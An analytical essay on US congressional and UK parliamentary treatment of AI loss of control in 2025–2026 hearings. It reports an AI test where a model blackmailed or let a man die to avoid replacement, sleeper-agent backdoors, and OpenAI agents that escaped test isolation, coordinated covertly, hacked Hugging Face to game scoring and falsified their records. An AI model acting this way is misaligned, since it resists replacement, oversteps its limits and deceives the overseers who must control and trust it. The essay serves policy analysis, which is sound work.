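Only two of the 13 senators mentioned AI in their questions, one about surveillance and the other about fraud. Nobody asked about China's progress in AI, loss of control, or the use of AI in cyberattacks, election interference or the military. The transcript attributes some of Mark Kelly's questions to Angus King and some of Jack Reed's to Mike Rounds, but none of those questions concerned AI, so the errors do not affect the count.

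James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, asked about international scammers. He told FBI director Kash Patel that AI had "accelerated this dramatically" and noted that the threat assessment had mentioned the problem, the only time a senator cited the assessment on AI. Lankford put losses to scams in 2024 at almost $17 billion and described online advertisements that sent victims to a fake FBI page, where they lost more money. His concern was domestic, but it fitted the officials' framing because the harm came from criminals abroad using AI as a tool.

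Patel then said that many of the scams came from guarded compounds in Cambodia, Burma and on the Thai border, and that the Chinese Communist Party backed them. He proposed persuading governments in the region to cut off the compounds' internet access, and shutting every compound down. Lankford had not mentioned China, so an agency head did turn a conversation about AI towards a hostile state. However, the subject until then had been ordinary criminals, not misaligned machines.

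Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, departed from the officials' framing by asking whether the FBI bought Americans' location data. Patel replied that it bought commercially available information, in line with the law, and that this had produced valuable intelligence. Wyden called buying such data without a warrant an "outrageous end run" around the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches, and said it was particularly dangerous when AI could comb through huge amounts of private information. He wanted Congress to pass the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which he was sponsoring.

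Wyden saw the danger as coming from the agencies whose chiefs were sitting in front of him. Cotton replied immediately, comparing the purchase of such data to searching rubbish left on the kerb. Wyden feared that the government would have too much control over a powerful tool. Neither man was talking about AI that acts outside human control, which would need a different law.

Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, raised election interference several times without mentioning AI, and complained that, for the first time since 2017, the assessment had left out foreign attempts to influence American elections. Susan Collins, a Republican, asked about Chinese hackers who had broken into American telecommunications companies, also without mentioning AI. Even senators who shared the agencies' concern about hostile states did not take up Gabbard's point that AI was making those states more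 dangerous.

Loss of control therefore never came up in the senators' questions. This counts somewhat against the rival claim that politicians find the danger easier to discuss once an agency head has mentioned it. But the senators didn't ask about China's progress in AI either, although Gabbard had named China as the leading competitor. They ignored nearly all of her message, rather than taking up the part about China and leaving out the danger.

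The obvious reason is the war with Iran, which was less than three weeks old. At least 13 American service members had died, and the head of the National Counterterrorism Center had resigned the day before. Tucker, Klepper and Groves (2026) reported in *Gabbard, Ratcliffe and Patel testify on worldwide threats* that Democrats pressed Gabbard about the war. Each senator had seven minutes, and few would have used any of that time on one sentence about autonomous machines. They could also have asked about AI in the closed session or in written questions, which were due two days later.

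The count covers only the Senate. The Daily Signal reported that Representatives Bera and Gottheimer questioned Gabbard closely at the House hearing, and that Gottheimer asked whether Israel had forced President Trump to attack Iran. That suggests the war was prominent there too, but it does not show whether any House member asked about AI. Committee hearings specifically on AI are a better test of what legislators ask when the subject is already on the agenda.

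### Whether the law explains the emphasis on foreign actors

American intelligence agencies deal mainly with foreign threats, so an agency may say little about a misbehaving American model because the subject is outside its job, whatever its staff think of the risk. In that case, its silence would not be evidence that the risk is low.

The hearing contains some direct support for this. When Jerry Moran, a Republican, asked how the war would affect American supplies to Ukraine, the head of the DIA, General James Adams, explained that his agency looks at "the foreign threat" and "a little bit less at friendly capabilities". He was talking about munitions, but an American AI model is a friendly capability in much the same sense. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, described his agency's work similarly, measuring how much it had learned about other countries. He reported that its collection of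 foreign intelligence on technology and AI had risen by 45%.

Legislators also challenge the involvement of intelligence agencies in domestic matters. Warner criticized Gabbard for attending an FBI search of an election office in Georgia, and asked why the intelligence community was "being deployed at all on a domestic issue". Gabbard replied that Congress had given her office responsibilities for election security. An intelligence chief who began investigating how American companies train their models could expect a similar question, and might leave the subject to others.

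However, the agencies also report on foreign dangers that nobody intends, such as the infectious diseases in Africa that Gabbard mentioned in her written Senate statement. They could therefore report on a Chinese model that its developers were unable to control, since it would be foreign, it could harm Americans, and they might hide the problem. Representative Jill Tokuda had asked about that possibility in June 2025. The law does not explain why Gabbard, in her statements, described China only as a competitor that might succeed with AI and never as one that might lose control of it.

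It also does not explain why the assessment dropped election interference, a foreign threat the agencies had covered for years. Gabbard gave a different explanation, telling Warner that the assessment matched the priorities the president had laid out. When King asked why it contained so little about climate change, which had featured in earlier reports, she said that including every driver of migration would make the document too long, and again referred to the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy.

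This is strong evidence that political direction shaped the assessment, because it comes from the official responsible for it. The order of subjects is also consistent with this. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) lists drug cartels, migration and terrorism among the main concerns in the opening part on the homeland, with technology in a separate part. Warner went further, saying that the agencies were "no longer being allowed to speak honestly" about elections. He is a political opponent of the administration, but the omission he complained about was real.

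The agency heads had reason to be careful. Timothy Haugh of the NSA and Jeffrey Kruse of the DIA had both testified at the House hearing in March 2025, as Lawfare's *No Bull* records. Neither was in his post a year later. Warner said the president had fired both directors, one for an assessment that contradicted the president's statements about Iran's nuclear programme.

Gabbard said in her written statement that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its capacity to enrich uranium after the American strikes of 2025. She left this out when she spoke, and said instead that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure. Warner accused her of omitting the parts that contradicted the president. She answered that she had been short of time, and later confirmed to Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, that the written version was still the agencies' assessment.

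The sentence about autonomous machines appears in all three versions. The administration could easily have cut it if it had wanted to keep loss of control out of the hearings. The agencies could still have faced pressure earlier, when they were deciding what to put in the assessment. But Gabbard's answers show political direction over elections, climate and the general order of priorities, and there is no comparable evidence for AI.

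The assessment also differed in part from the administration's strategy. The National Interest (2026) judged it sharper and strategically sounder than the intelligence analysis in the National Security Strategy and the National Defense Strategy, and praised its treatment of cyber threats and of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies with a long-standing interest in those four countries would probably have written about their AI programmes under any president. The agencies' remit therefore explains the emphasis on foreign competitors better than political direction does, although political direction better explains which foreign threats were omitted.

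The assessment's time frame gave the agencies another reason to say little about loss of control. According to its introduction, quoted in Liberty Nation News' *2026 Annual Threat Assessment Released* (2026), the assessment concentrates on the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year". An official who expected AI systems to escape human control in the 2030s could leave out that danger without thinking it small. But the introduction also allows for threats where early attention might prevent something worse, so the time frame did not exclude loss of control. The first widely discussed AI agent incidents came about four months later, within the year the assessment focused on.

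## Congressional hearings on AI with and without security witnesses

None of the 13 senators who questioned the intelligence chiefs in March 2026 asked about loss of control, but they were preoccupied with the Iran war. Five other sessions, between June 2025 and July 2026, gave members of Congress more time to discuss AI. Three were security hearings, held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), a House Homeland Security subcommittee and the House Intelligence Committee. The other two were a roundtable of two House Oversight subcommittees and a panel of researchers that Senator Bernie Sanders convened.

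No serving official from a security agency testified at any of the five hearings. The witnesses closest to the agencies were former officials and a Google executive who tracks hackers. Only a serving official can tell Congress what an agency has concluded, though these witnesses may know a great deal about threats.

| Session | Witnesses with a security background | Members who raised loss of control or misalignment | Remedies members proposed |
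|---|---|---|---|
| China committee, 25 June 2025 | A defence strategist and a former Pentagon official | Four of the 14 who spoke | Chip tracking; keeping Chinese models out of government; alignment rules for AGI |
| Oversight roundtable, 16 April 2026 | A former Pentagon official | Eli Crane, in general terms; John McGuire, about models that refuse orders | Less regulation; "common sense guardrails" |
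| Sanders panel, 29 April 2026 | None | Sanders | International cooperation |
| Homeland Security subcommittee, 4 June 2026 | Google's head of threat intelligence and a former government cyber adviser | None directly; Delia Ramirez asked about an autonomous system's mistake | Mandatory vetting of new models; American alternatives to Chinese models; limits on surveillance |
| Intelligence Committee, 21 July 2026 | Four former officials | None in the opening statements or press accounts | Better counterintelligence; pre-emptive moves against adversaries |

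### The China committee and *The Matrix*

The House Select Committee on the CCP called its June 2025 hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by declaring a "new Cold War" and accusing the CCP of stealing technology and smuggling chips (transcript in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He was promoting his Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to report their location.

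Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, raised loss of control before any witness had spoken. He played a clip from *The Matrix* and described its machines as "a rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. He then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". This conflated two threats, since the machines in the film have no human masters, while a Chinese system that spied on Americans might be doing what its owners wanted.

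Krishnamoorthi said that nobody should release an AI system until they knew it was safe, "whether it is American AI or Chinese AI". He was drafting an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. No other bill mentioned at the hearing was aimed at misalignment.

Two of the three witnesses also came prepared to discuss the subject. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, argued that the United States was in two races with China: the familiar one for economic and military advantage, and another to superintelligence. He called the second race "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system. He asked Congress for a classified programme to test models for loss of control and weaponisation.

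Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished between misuse of AI and "actions which are not intended by their creators". He cited the Anthropic blackmail test, which Lord Goldsmith later described in the House of Lords, as an example of the second. The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, runs a defence think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. He warned that America could lose to China by failing to protect its secrets, or by becoming too frightened of AI to move quickly.

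### How members responded

Krishnamoorthi asked Clark about another Anthropic experiment, in which an AI called Alex learned that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it. Alex let Kyle die when given the chance. Clark said that the company put models in extreme situations to study them. Krishnamoorthi pressed him until he confirmed the result, then ran out of time.

Neal Dunn, a Republican, had read about the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter and asked whether he should worry that his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data. Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it. He suggested looking at Chinese models instead, since Americans would not find out if those misbehaved. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could act one way for six months and then another. Clark replied that somebody could train a model to be a "sleeper agent" that seemed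 harmless until it received a trigger word, and that an Anthropic team would need about a month to check one model for this.

"I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. In three questions, the subject had moved from an American model that misbehaved on its own to a Chinese model that someone might have sabotaged. Security agencies are said to cause this kind of shift, but here an AI company executive caused it.

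Clark's point was reasonable, because the US government can't inspect a Chinese laboratory. But he had already told the committee that models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests, and developers don't fix a fault by publishing it. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it has a reason to prefer that Congress worry about their models.

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked the broadest question. She was concerned that China, Russia or "any nation-state, including our own" might lose control of its AI systems, and she asked whether this could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers, and nobody discussed the question aloud.

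Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, began by saying that the government should get out of innovators' way. He then said that AI would soon do its own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control, but he asked how the United States could use this while preventing China from doing the same. Clark answered that nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor.

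Moran also asked what red line China must not cross. Beall said that danger began when a system could build its successors, and that the government had to be involved in testing by then. That line applies to American and Chinese laboratories alike. Moran "absolutely" agreed and repeated that America had to win the race, but did not say whether American companies should also stop at the line.

Ro Khanna, a Democrat, came closest to proposing a binding check when he asked whether high-risk uses of AI should require third-party verification. Clark thought it was too early for such a requirement because nobody had agreed on the tests, but he hoped to have standard ones within a year.

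No member cited a security agency for a claim about AI. Krishnamoorthi and Dunn relied on Anthropic's experiments, and Tokuda relied on Beall's testimony. Krishnamoorthi had also met Clark before the hearing. The discussion of loss of control drew much more on Anthropic and Beall's policy group than on the intelligence services. It was also bipartisan, since two of the four members who raised the issue were Republicans.

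### Google as a source of threat intelligence

The Homeland Security subcommittee's June 2026 hearing was about how advanced models, AI agents and coding tools were changing cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, asked his audience to imagine a Chinese state hacker with a model that could find software flaws faster than any human team, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). He also worried that terrorists or others could use AI to build biological weapons, and that Chinese models could become the world's default because they were free. He described AI agents as "an entirely new attack surface".

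Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, was the closest to an agency witness. She had 27 years of intelligence experience and was an Air Force Reserve officer, but she testified for Google. Her written statement, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), described the group's job as building "the most complete threat picture to disrupt adversaries", which is close to how an intelligence agency might describe its own.

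Joyce gave details that the agency heads had not given in their open hearing. She said Google had found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Her team had seen criminals advertise chatbots without safeguards for as little as $99 a month, though some of the advertisements were scams. She also passed on the government's judgment that Chinese hackers had entered American infrastructure to prepare for a possible attack, not just to spy. So members heard an agency's conclusion from a company that was also recommending its own four-step security framework.

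Google's threat analysts look for attackers, so their findings would naturally be about misuse. Joyce told members that criminals did not need the newest models because they could write exploits by building software around older ones. This is useful evidence about misuse, but the analysts would probably not be the first to notice a model acting against its operator's wishes.

Chris Meserole also spoke from inside the industry, as head of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are six large AI developers. His main worry was distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one and leaves out the safeguards. Jack Cable, who now runs a software security company, previously advised the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber-defence agency. He stressed that defenders were too slow. Anthropic had found and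 reported 1,500 software flaws with help from its model Mythos, and only 6% had been fixed.

Only the fourth witness, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, treated the security agencies as part of the problem. He said that the NSA sometimes kept software flaws secret to use them for spying, which left American infrastructure exposed. He also feared that the FBI would use AI to search Americans' communications without a warrant.

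Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Guariglia who would be responsible if an autonomous system protecting a city's water supply wrongly decided that a healthy computer had been hacked, shut off access and caused a failure. He did not know, and he was not sure what recourse the residents would have. Her example involved no attacker. The system might have made a simple error rather than pursued a wrong goal, but this was the hearing's only substantial exchange about an AI system causing harm by itself.

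Near the end, Ogles said the last thing anyone wanted was to "create Skynet or an observation tool that suddenly gets away from us". Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He was replying to Guariglia's remarks on government surveillance, and nobody pursued the idea.

### Vetting models before someone sells them to Putin

Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, made the strongest safety proposal at the June 2026 hearing, compulsory vetting of new models, out of fear of hostile actors. He said the country had been lucky with Mythos, because Anthropic chose to warn the government and other companies before making such a powerful hacking tool widely available. Another developer, he said, might have sold it "to Putin first or to the highest bidder". Two days before the hearing, President Trump had ordered officials to set up early government access to new models, but companies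 could choose whether to take part.

Cable preferred the voluntary approach because he wanted defenders to get new models quickly. Joyce said that AI was too important not to regulate and too important not to regulate well, which left Google free to support or oppose almost any particular rule. Meserole urged the government to rely on the expertise of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, but did not say whether vetting should be compulsory.

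Ramirez took a similar position out of a different fear. She wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release, but her opening statement was mainly about the government using AI to track immigrants and other people in America.

Compulsory vetting could help against misalignment even if its supporters were worried only about Vladimir Putin, because testers with early access can look for more than one danger. Whether it helps depends on what they test. Ogles described the president's order as creating classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities. Those benchmarks would cover part of what Beall had called weaponisation a year earlier, but would not include the loss-of-control tests he had also requested.

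The headline of the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release about the hearing, highlighted the witnesses' calls for American leadership in developing and deploying advanced AI and mentioned neither proposal.

### Former officials and the spies in AI laboratories

The House Intelligence Committee held its July 2026 hearing, "25 Years After 9/11: Confronting the Next Generation of Threats", as part of a year-long review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. In his opening statement, chairman Rick Crawford listed AI alongside quantum computing, drones, and cyber and biological threats, then turned to Chinese and Russian spying (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing*, 2026).

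Elise Stefanik, who led the review, blamed the attacks of 2001 partly on a "failure of imagination". She listed AI as a threat in its own right, without saying who might use it, so the threat could include systems that cause harm without an enemy directing them. But she then called for "preemptive moves to thwart our adversaries", which would address only threats that involve an adversary.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026) named three witnesses: H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser; Seth Jones, who once worked for US Special Operations Command; and Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush. Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, joined them. All four had served in government, but none had led an intelligence agency, and they spoke for themselves.

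The witnesses' main warning about AI was that foreign spies wanted to steal it. Cilluffo said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models, as Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports. McMaster complained that two decades of counterterrorism had drawn resources away from catching Chinese spies. Buchanan wanted much tougher enforcement against chip smuggling and criticised the administration for easing chip export controls. Better counterintelligence would help protect the companies' models from theft, but it would not reveal faults in them.

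Buchanan also told the committee that AI was advancing faster than government institutions could adapt, and that private companies were driving it, which left the government less able to understand or shape it. This problem would exist without China. But the examples of harm in IANS's *US warned China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat* (2026) were cyberespionage, ransomware and malicious software, all of them attacks by people.

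In his written testimony, *25 Years After 9/11*, Jones treated AI only as something adversaries use, for instance in drone swarms or influence campaigns. He also mentioned a Russian and Chinese campaign to spread disinformation about American AI data centres. He recommended renewing the government's lapsed power to collect foreigners' communications, strengthening the law on foreign agents and reconsidering whether the country needed a Director of National Intelligence, none of which concerned how companies train or test their models.

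Cilluffo and Jones returned for a later hearing on whether the government's security institutions were out of date. According to the House Intelligence Committee, Crawford said at the hearing that AI was "accelerating" the reach of foreign intelligence services that work with cartels, criminals and hackers. Feith, the third witness, opened *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* with an imagined scene of Chinese drones rising from trucks and farms next to American bomber bases. When a committee repeatedly hears from the same few specialists in hostile states, its hearings will probably continue to focus on those states.

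### The Oversight roundtable

The Oversight session of April 2026, "Artificial Intelligence and American Power: Leadership, Security, and Prosperity", is an imperfect comparison because security was part of its purpose. One of the two subcommittees deals with military and foreign affairs. According to the announcement, *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, 2026), the discussion would cover cyber operations and deterring foreign adversaries. Beall was a guest again. The other guests came from industry, universities and a technology think tank, and included the chief technology officer of the tractor maker John Deere.

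Eric Burlison, a Republican and former software engineer, opened a 2026 roundtable on AI by citing China's plan to lead the world in the technology by 2030. He argued that government red tape did not make AI safer and only slowed American companies "while our adversaries sprint ahead unchecked" (House Oversight Committee, *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity*, 2026). Like Ben Spencer and Lord Markham in Westminster, he made this argument without citing a security agency.

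*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) recounts that the other members soon raised different worries, including pornographic deepfakes, federal employees putting sensitive data into chatbots, energy use and the role of AI in the Iran war. Min, a Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for the effects on ordinary people. Maxwell Frost, another Democrat, doubted that Congress would put guardrails in place before "the house is on fire" in ten years' time.

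Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), did not think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the federal government to fund serious research into AI safety and how models work. The rest of his case was more optimistic. ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026) says that raising annual productivity growth by one percentage point would make the American economy 22% larger by 2045.

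John McGuire, a Republican, worried that an AI system might stop the American military from using lethal force because it had decided that this was immoral. The officer giving the order would see this as misalignment, but a developer that had trained the model to refuse such orders would see it as working properly. McGuire's concern is the opposite of that of most people who fear misalignment, who imagine a machine that is too willing to do harm. A law that required AI to follow "human values", as Krishnamoorthi proposed, would have to specify whose values prevail.

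On the same day, the China committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Moolenaar told the committee that chip smuggling was "a pervasive threat" (Rosen, 2026, *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*). The contrast between the two hearings can't simply be credited to their witnesses, because the China committee had already announced its subject in the title.

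### Sanders and the researchers

Sanders held his panel on the evening of 29 April. FindTube lists the recording as *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. It was one senator's event rather than a committee hearing where members of both parties took turns. The panellists were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; and Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, two scholars who joined from China. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that Sanders opened by saying that very rich and powerful people were building "a runaway train with no brakes".

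According to Responsible Statecraft, Krueger compared building superintelligence to "summoning an alien species" and thought companies might build it within five years. He also explained how a misaligned agent could escape control and said researchers cannot yet reliably tell when alignment has failed, according to Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), an AI-written summary. The panel also discussed an experiment very similar to Anthropic's blackmail test.

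Sanders's panel went much further into the causes of misalignment than any of the three security hearings. He chose the subject and speakers for that purpose, so the panel shows what a senator can do without security witnesses, but not what Congress would discuss without them.

### Whether the witnesses made the difference

The China committee's 2025 hearing had the most exchanges between members and witnesses on loss of control, even though it focused heavily on security. This counts against the simple version of the claim about security agencies, that any meeting about hostile states leaves no room for misaligned AI. The more obvious difference is that Clark and Beall, who testified at this hearing, both wanted to talk about loss of control, while the witnesses in June and July 2026 had mostly come to talk about attackers.

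But committee leaders choose witnesses to suit their subject. In June 2026, Cilluffo's *Director's note* to his institute's readers discussed Anthropic's proposal for a possible slowdown and its warning that AI might soon be able to build itself. A month later, press coverage of a hearing on threats to the nation since 9/11 quoted him on Chinese spies, cyber operations and weapons. He evidently knew about the risk of AI building itself, so the hearing's purpose probably influenced what he said.

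Beall is a similar case. In June 2025 he gave the China committee a detailed warning about superintelligence. According to the report of the April 2026 roundtable, he warned that America could lose its lead in AI if Congress neglected national security. Someone who read only that report would take him for a conventional hawk, though he may well have said more that day.

The small number of speakers adds to the difficulty. Four of the 14 members who spoke in June 2025, or 29%, raised loss of control or misalignment. If every member of Congress had that same chance of raising either topic, nobody would do so in about 26% of hearings with four speakers, (10/14)^4. The Homeland Security subcommittee's hearing had four speakers, Ramirez, Fong, Magaziner and Ogles, and they might simply have had other interests.

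By the same calculation, the probability that none of the 13 senators at the March 2026 threat hearing would raise the subject is only about 1%, so chance is a poor explanation for their silence. But that figure is accurate only if members choose their questions independently of one another and of the agenda, which they do not really do.

Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, made AI hacking an immediate problem for banks and water companies. After that, a subcommittee responsible for infrastructure would have discussed it no matter who testified.

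### Does the winner of the race control the prize?

Members and witnesses cited the rivalry with China to argue both for and against safety measures. Dusty Johnson, a Republican on the China committee, made the most direct case against them, calling safety and speed "conflicting values" and asking whether too much concern for safety could slow America down. Mahnken answered "Absolutely" and said he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

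Clark disagreed. He argued that airbags and seat belts had made people more willing to buy cars, and that safer AI would likewise help American companies sell their products around the world. The comparison works for faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot giving bad advice, but less well for loss of control. A buyer pays for an airbag to protect their own family, whereas keeping a model under control mostly benefits other people. Clark told Johnson that his company had not seen a trade-off between safety and speed, but later told Khanna that compulsory testing raised the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible".

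Beall thought a serious accident would provoke a regulatory backlash like the one that followed accidents in nuclear power, so modest rules now could prevent crippling ones later. He added that America's speed mattered only relative to China's. If chip controls slowed China, American developers could be more careful and still stay ahead. On this view, a measure against a hostile state also gives companies time to work on safety, though chip controls don't require them to use it that way.

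These arguments depend on whether the country that builds superintelligence first can control it. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. If so, falling behind is the greatest danger and delay is hard to justify. But if people might lose control of such a system, as Beall said, getting there first offers much less protection, and a careless country that wins the race could do as much harm as a hostile one.

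Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reached the same conclusion as Torres. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (January 2026), he based it on the fact that AI helps to improve other AI, so the leader in the race keeps pulling further ahead. The same fact had alarmed Beall, whose red line was a system that could build its own successors.

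Rivalry can also be a reason to negotiate. Seth Moulton, a Democrat on the China committee, trusted American companies, but not China, to follow good norms, so he wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Beall wanted American dominance but also suggested a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. Mahnken thought any agreement was a long way off.

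Sanders acted on the idea by inviting Chinese scholars. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised him for it, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could sit down too. Zeng runs an institute for AI safety in Beijing, so at least some people in China were having the conversation that Mahnken doubted, though this doesn't show whether Chinese companies or the army listen to them.

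The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that Sanders planned a closed briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The three speakers were Tegmark, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, none of them from China or a security agency.

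## How legislators described the AI agent incidents of summer 2026

Ajeya Cotra, one of the speakers Sanders chose for his closed briefing, had spent several days at OpenAI's offices that summer. She and two other researchers were investigating how the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026. No spy, terrorist or criminal had told the agents to do it, so a legislator who thought of AI mainly as a weapon for enemies would have to describe this attack differently.

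### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Cotra is on its staff.

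Many of the agents had impossible tasks, though OpenAI had not intended this, and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked, not to steal the answers. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in regardless.

This was clearly misalignment, since the agents pursued a score instead of the skill that OpenAI wanted the score to measure. It was also a loss of control if that means escaping oversight for a time, since hundreds of agents coordinated for days without permission. But it fell well short of the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

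METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it identified in the text every removal important to the conclusions. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. The scope of METR's work also excluded earlier incidents during training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

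OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May and blamed a systemic failure of both alignment and security, as Otto reported in *OpenAI* (2026). Politicians could cite the alignment failure to argue for changes in how companies train their models, or the security failure to argue for stronger barriers around them.

### The British government blames weak controls

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, on 4 September. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), cited no security agency. She said that "several" OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face. Nine days earlier, METR had put the number at about 700. She asked whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

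Three days later, Narayan made a written statement to the Commons, *Artificial intelligence update* (HCWS314; Narayan, 2026). He described several cases in which agents had taken serious actions "beyond what their operators intended". OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported such cases. His wording is almost a definition of misalignment, but he called the events "incidents" and didn't use the terms "misalignment", "loss of control" or "rogue".

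Narayan openly acknowledged that the agents had got around technical controls, entered real systems, set up their own channels of communication and, in some cases, tried to get people to act for them in the real world. He then gave reasons for calm. Every case arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and kept treating the real internet as part of it. Mistaking a real target for a simulated one is a different fault from knowingly exceeding instructions, and a minister could reasonably find it less alarming.

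He treated the incidents as security failures, writing that the models "were operating without sufficiently robust controls to contain them". He wrote that the existing good practice the NCSC advised, together with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He named the NCSC seven times and AISI ten times, and did not mention MI5.

The minister relied on the authority of the NCSC, a security agency, to explain autonomous AI. He used it to reassure MPs and did not invoke a hostile state. The NCSC focuses on how to contain an agent, and his account largely left out why an agent would try to escape. Attention moved away from misaligned AI, but towards containment and detection rather than hostile actors.

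A good argument for the minister's approach is that a barrier that holds is useful whatever the agent behind it is trying to do, and engineers know more about building barriers than about giving a model the right goals. However, METR found that the OpenAI agents had researched ways of falsifying their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts it checked contained small falsifications. Monitoring is less dependable when the monitored system can alter what the monitors see. Narayan also acknowledged that the organisations affected had met their own countries' cyber-security standards, and that there could be a significant risk if AI advanced faster than people's ability to "secure, control, or reliably direct" it.

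In line with this diagnosis, he listed £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a government team that could respond to AI agent incidents. Another £210 million was for the cyber-security of public services and £90 million for that of the wider economy. The government would consider tightening its cyber-security rules to cover autonomous systems. AISI had stopped the work that led to its own incident, and was restricting its agents' internet access and monitoring its tests in real time.

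Narayan announced no duty on AI companies to report incidents and no new legal requirement for how they train or contain their models, so the statement did not answer Onwurah's question about voluntary commitments. Nearly a year earlier, after the head of MI5 gave a speech about a possible future danger, Lord Hanson had told a peer that the government was working to "reduce misalignment risks". Narayan avoided the word "misalignment", even though misaligned agents had by then broken into a real company. One possible reason is that the word draws attention to developers' methods, and so to regulating developers, which the government had not decided to do. The involvement of the government's own institute was probably another reason.

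### OpenAI's evidence to MPs

On 22 September, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published invitations for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to appear before it on 13 October. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) sets out its planned questions, including whether the law should require safety tests before release and whether companies would accept compulsory reporting of deception, unauthorised copying and "evidence that human control may be failing". These questions concern how the models behave rather than who might steal or misuse them.

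McCallum gave his 2026 speech on the day of the session, but the committee had set the date at least three weeks earlier, so the speech cannot have prompted the session. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists 11 witnesses: four independent researchers, four company representatives, the director of AISI and two senior civil servants. None came from MI5, GCHQ or the NCSC.

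The committee first heard from the researchers, some of whom had left AI companies over safety. One former OpenAI employee said that an Anthropic employee had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). The committee put the researchers' evidence directly to the companies.

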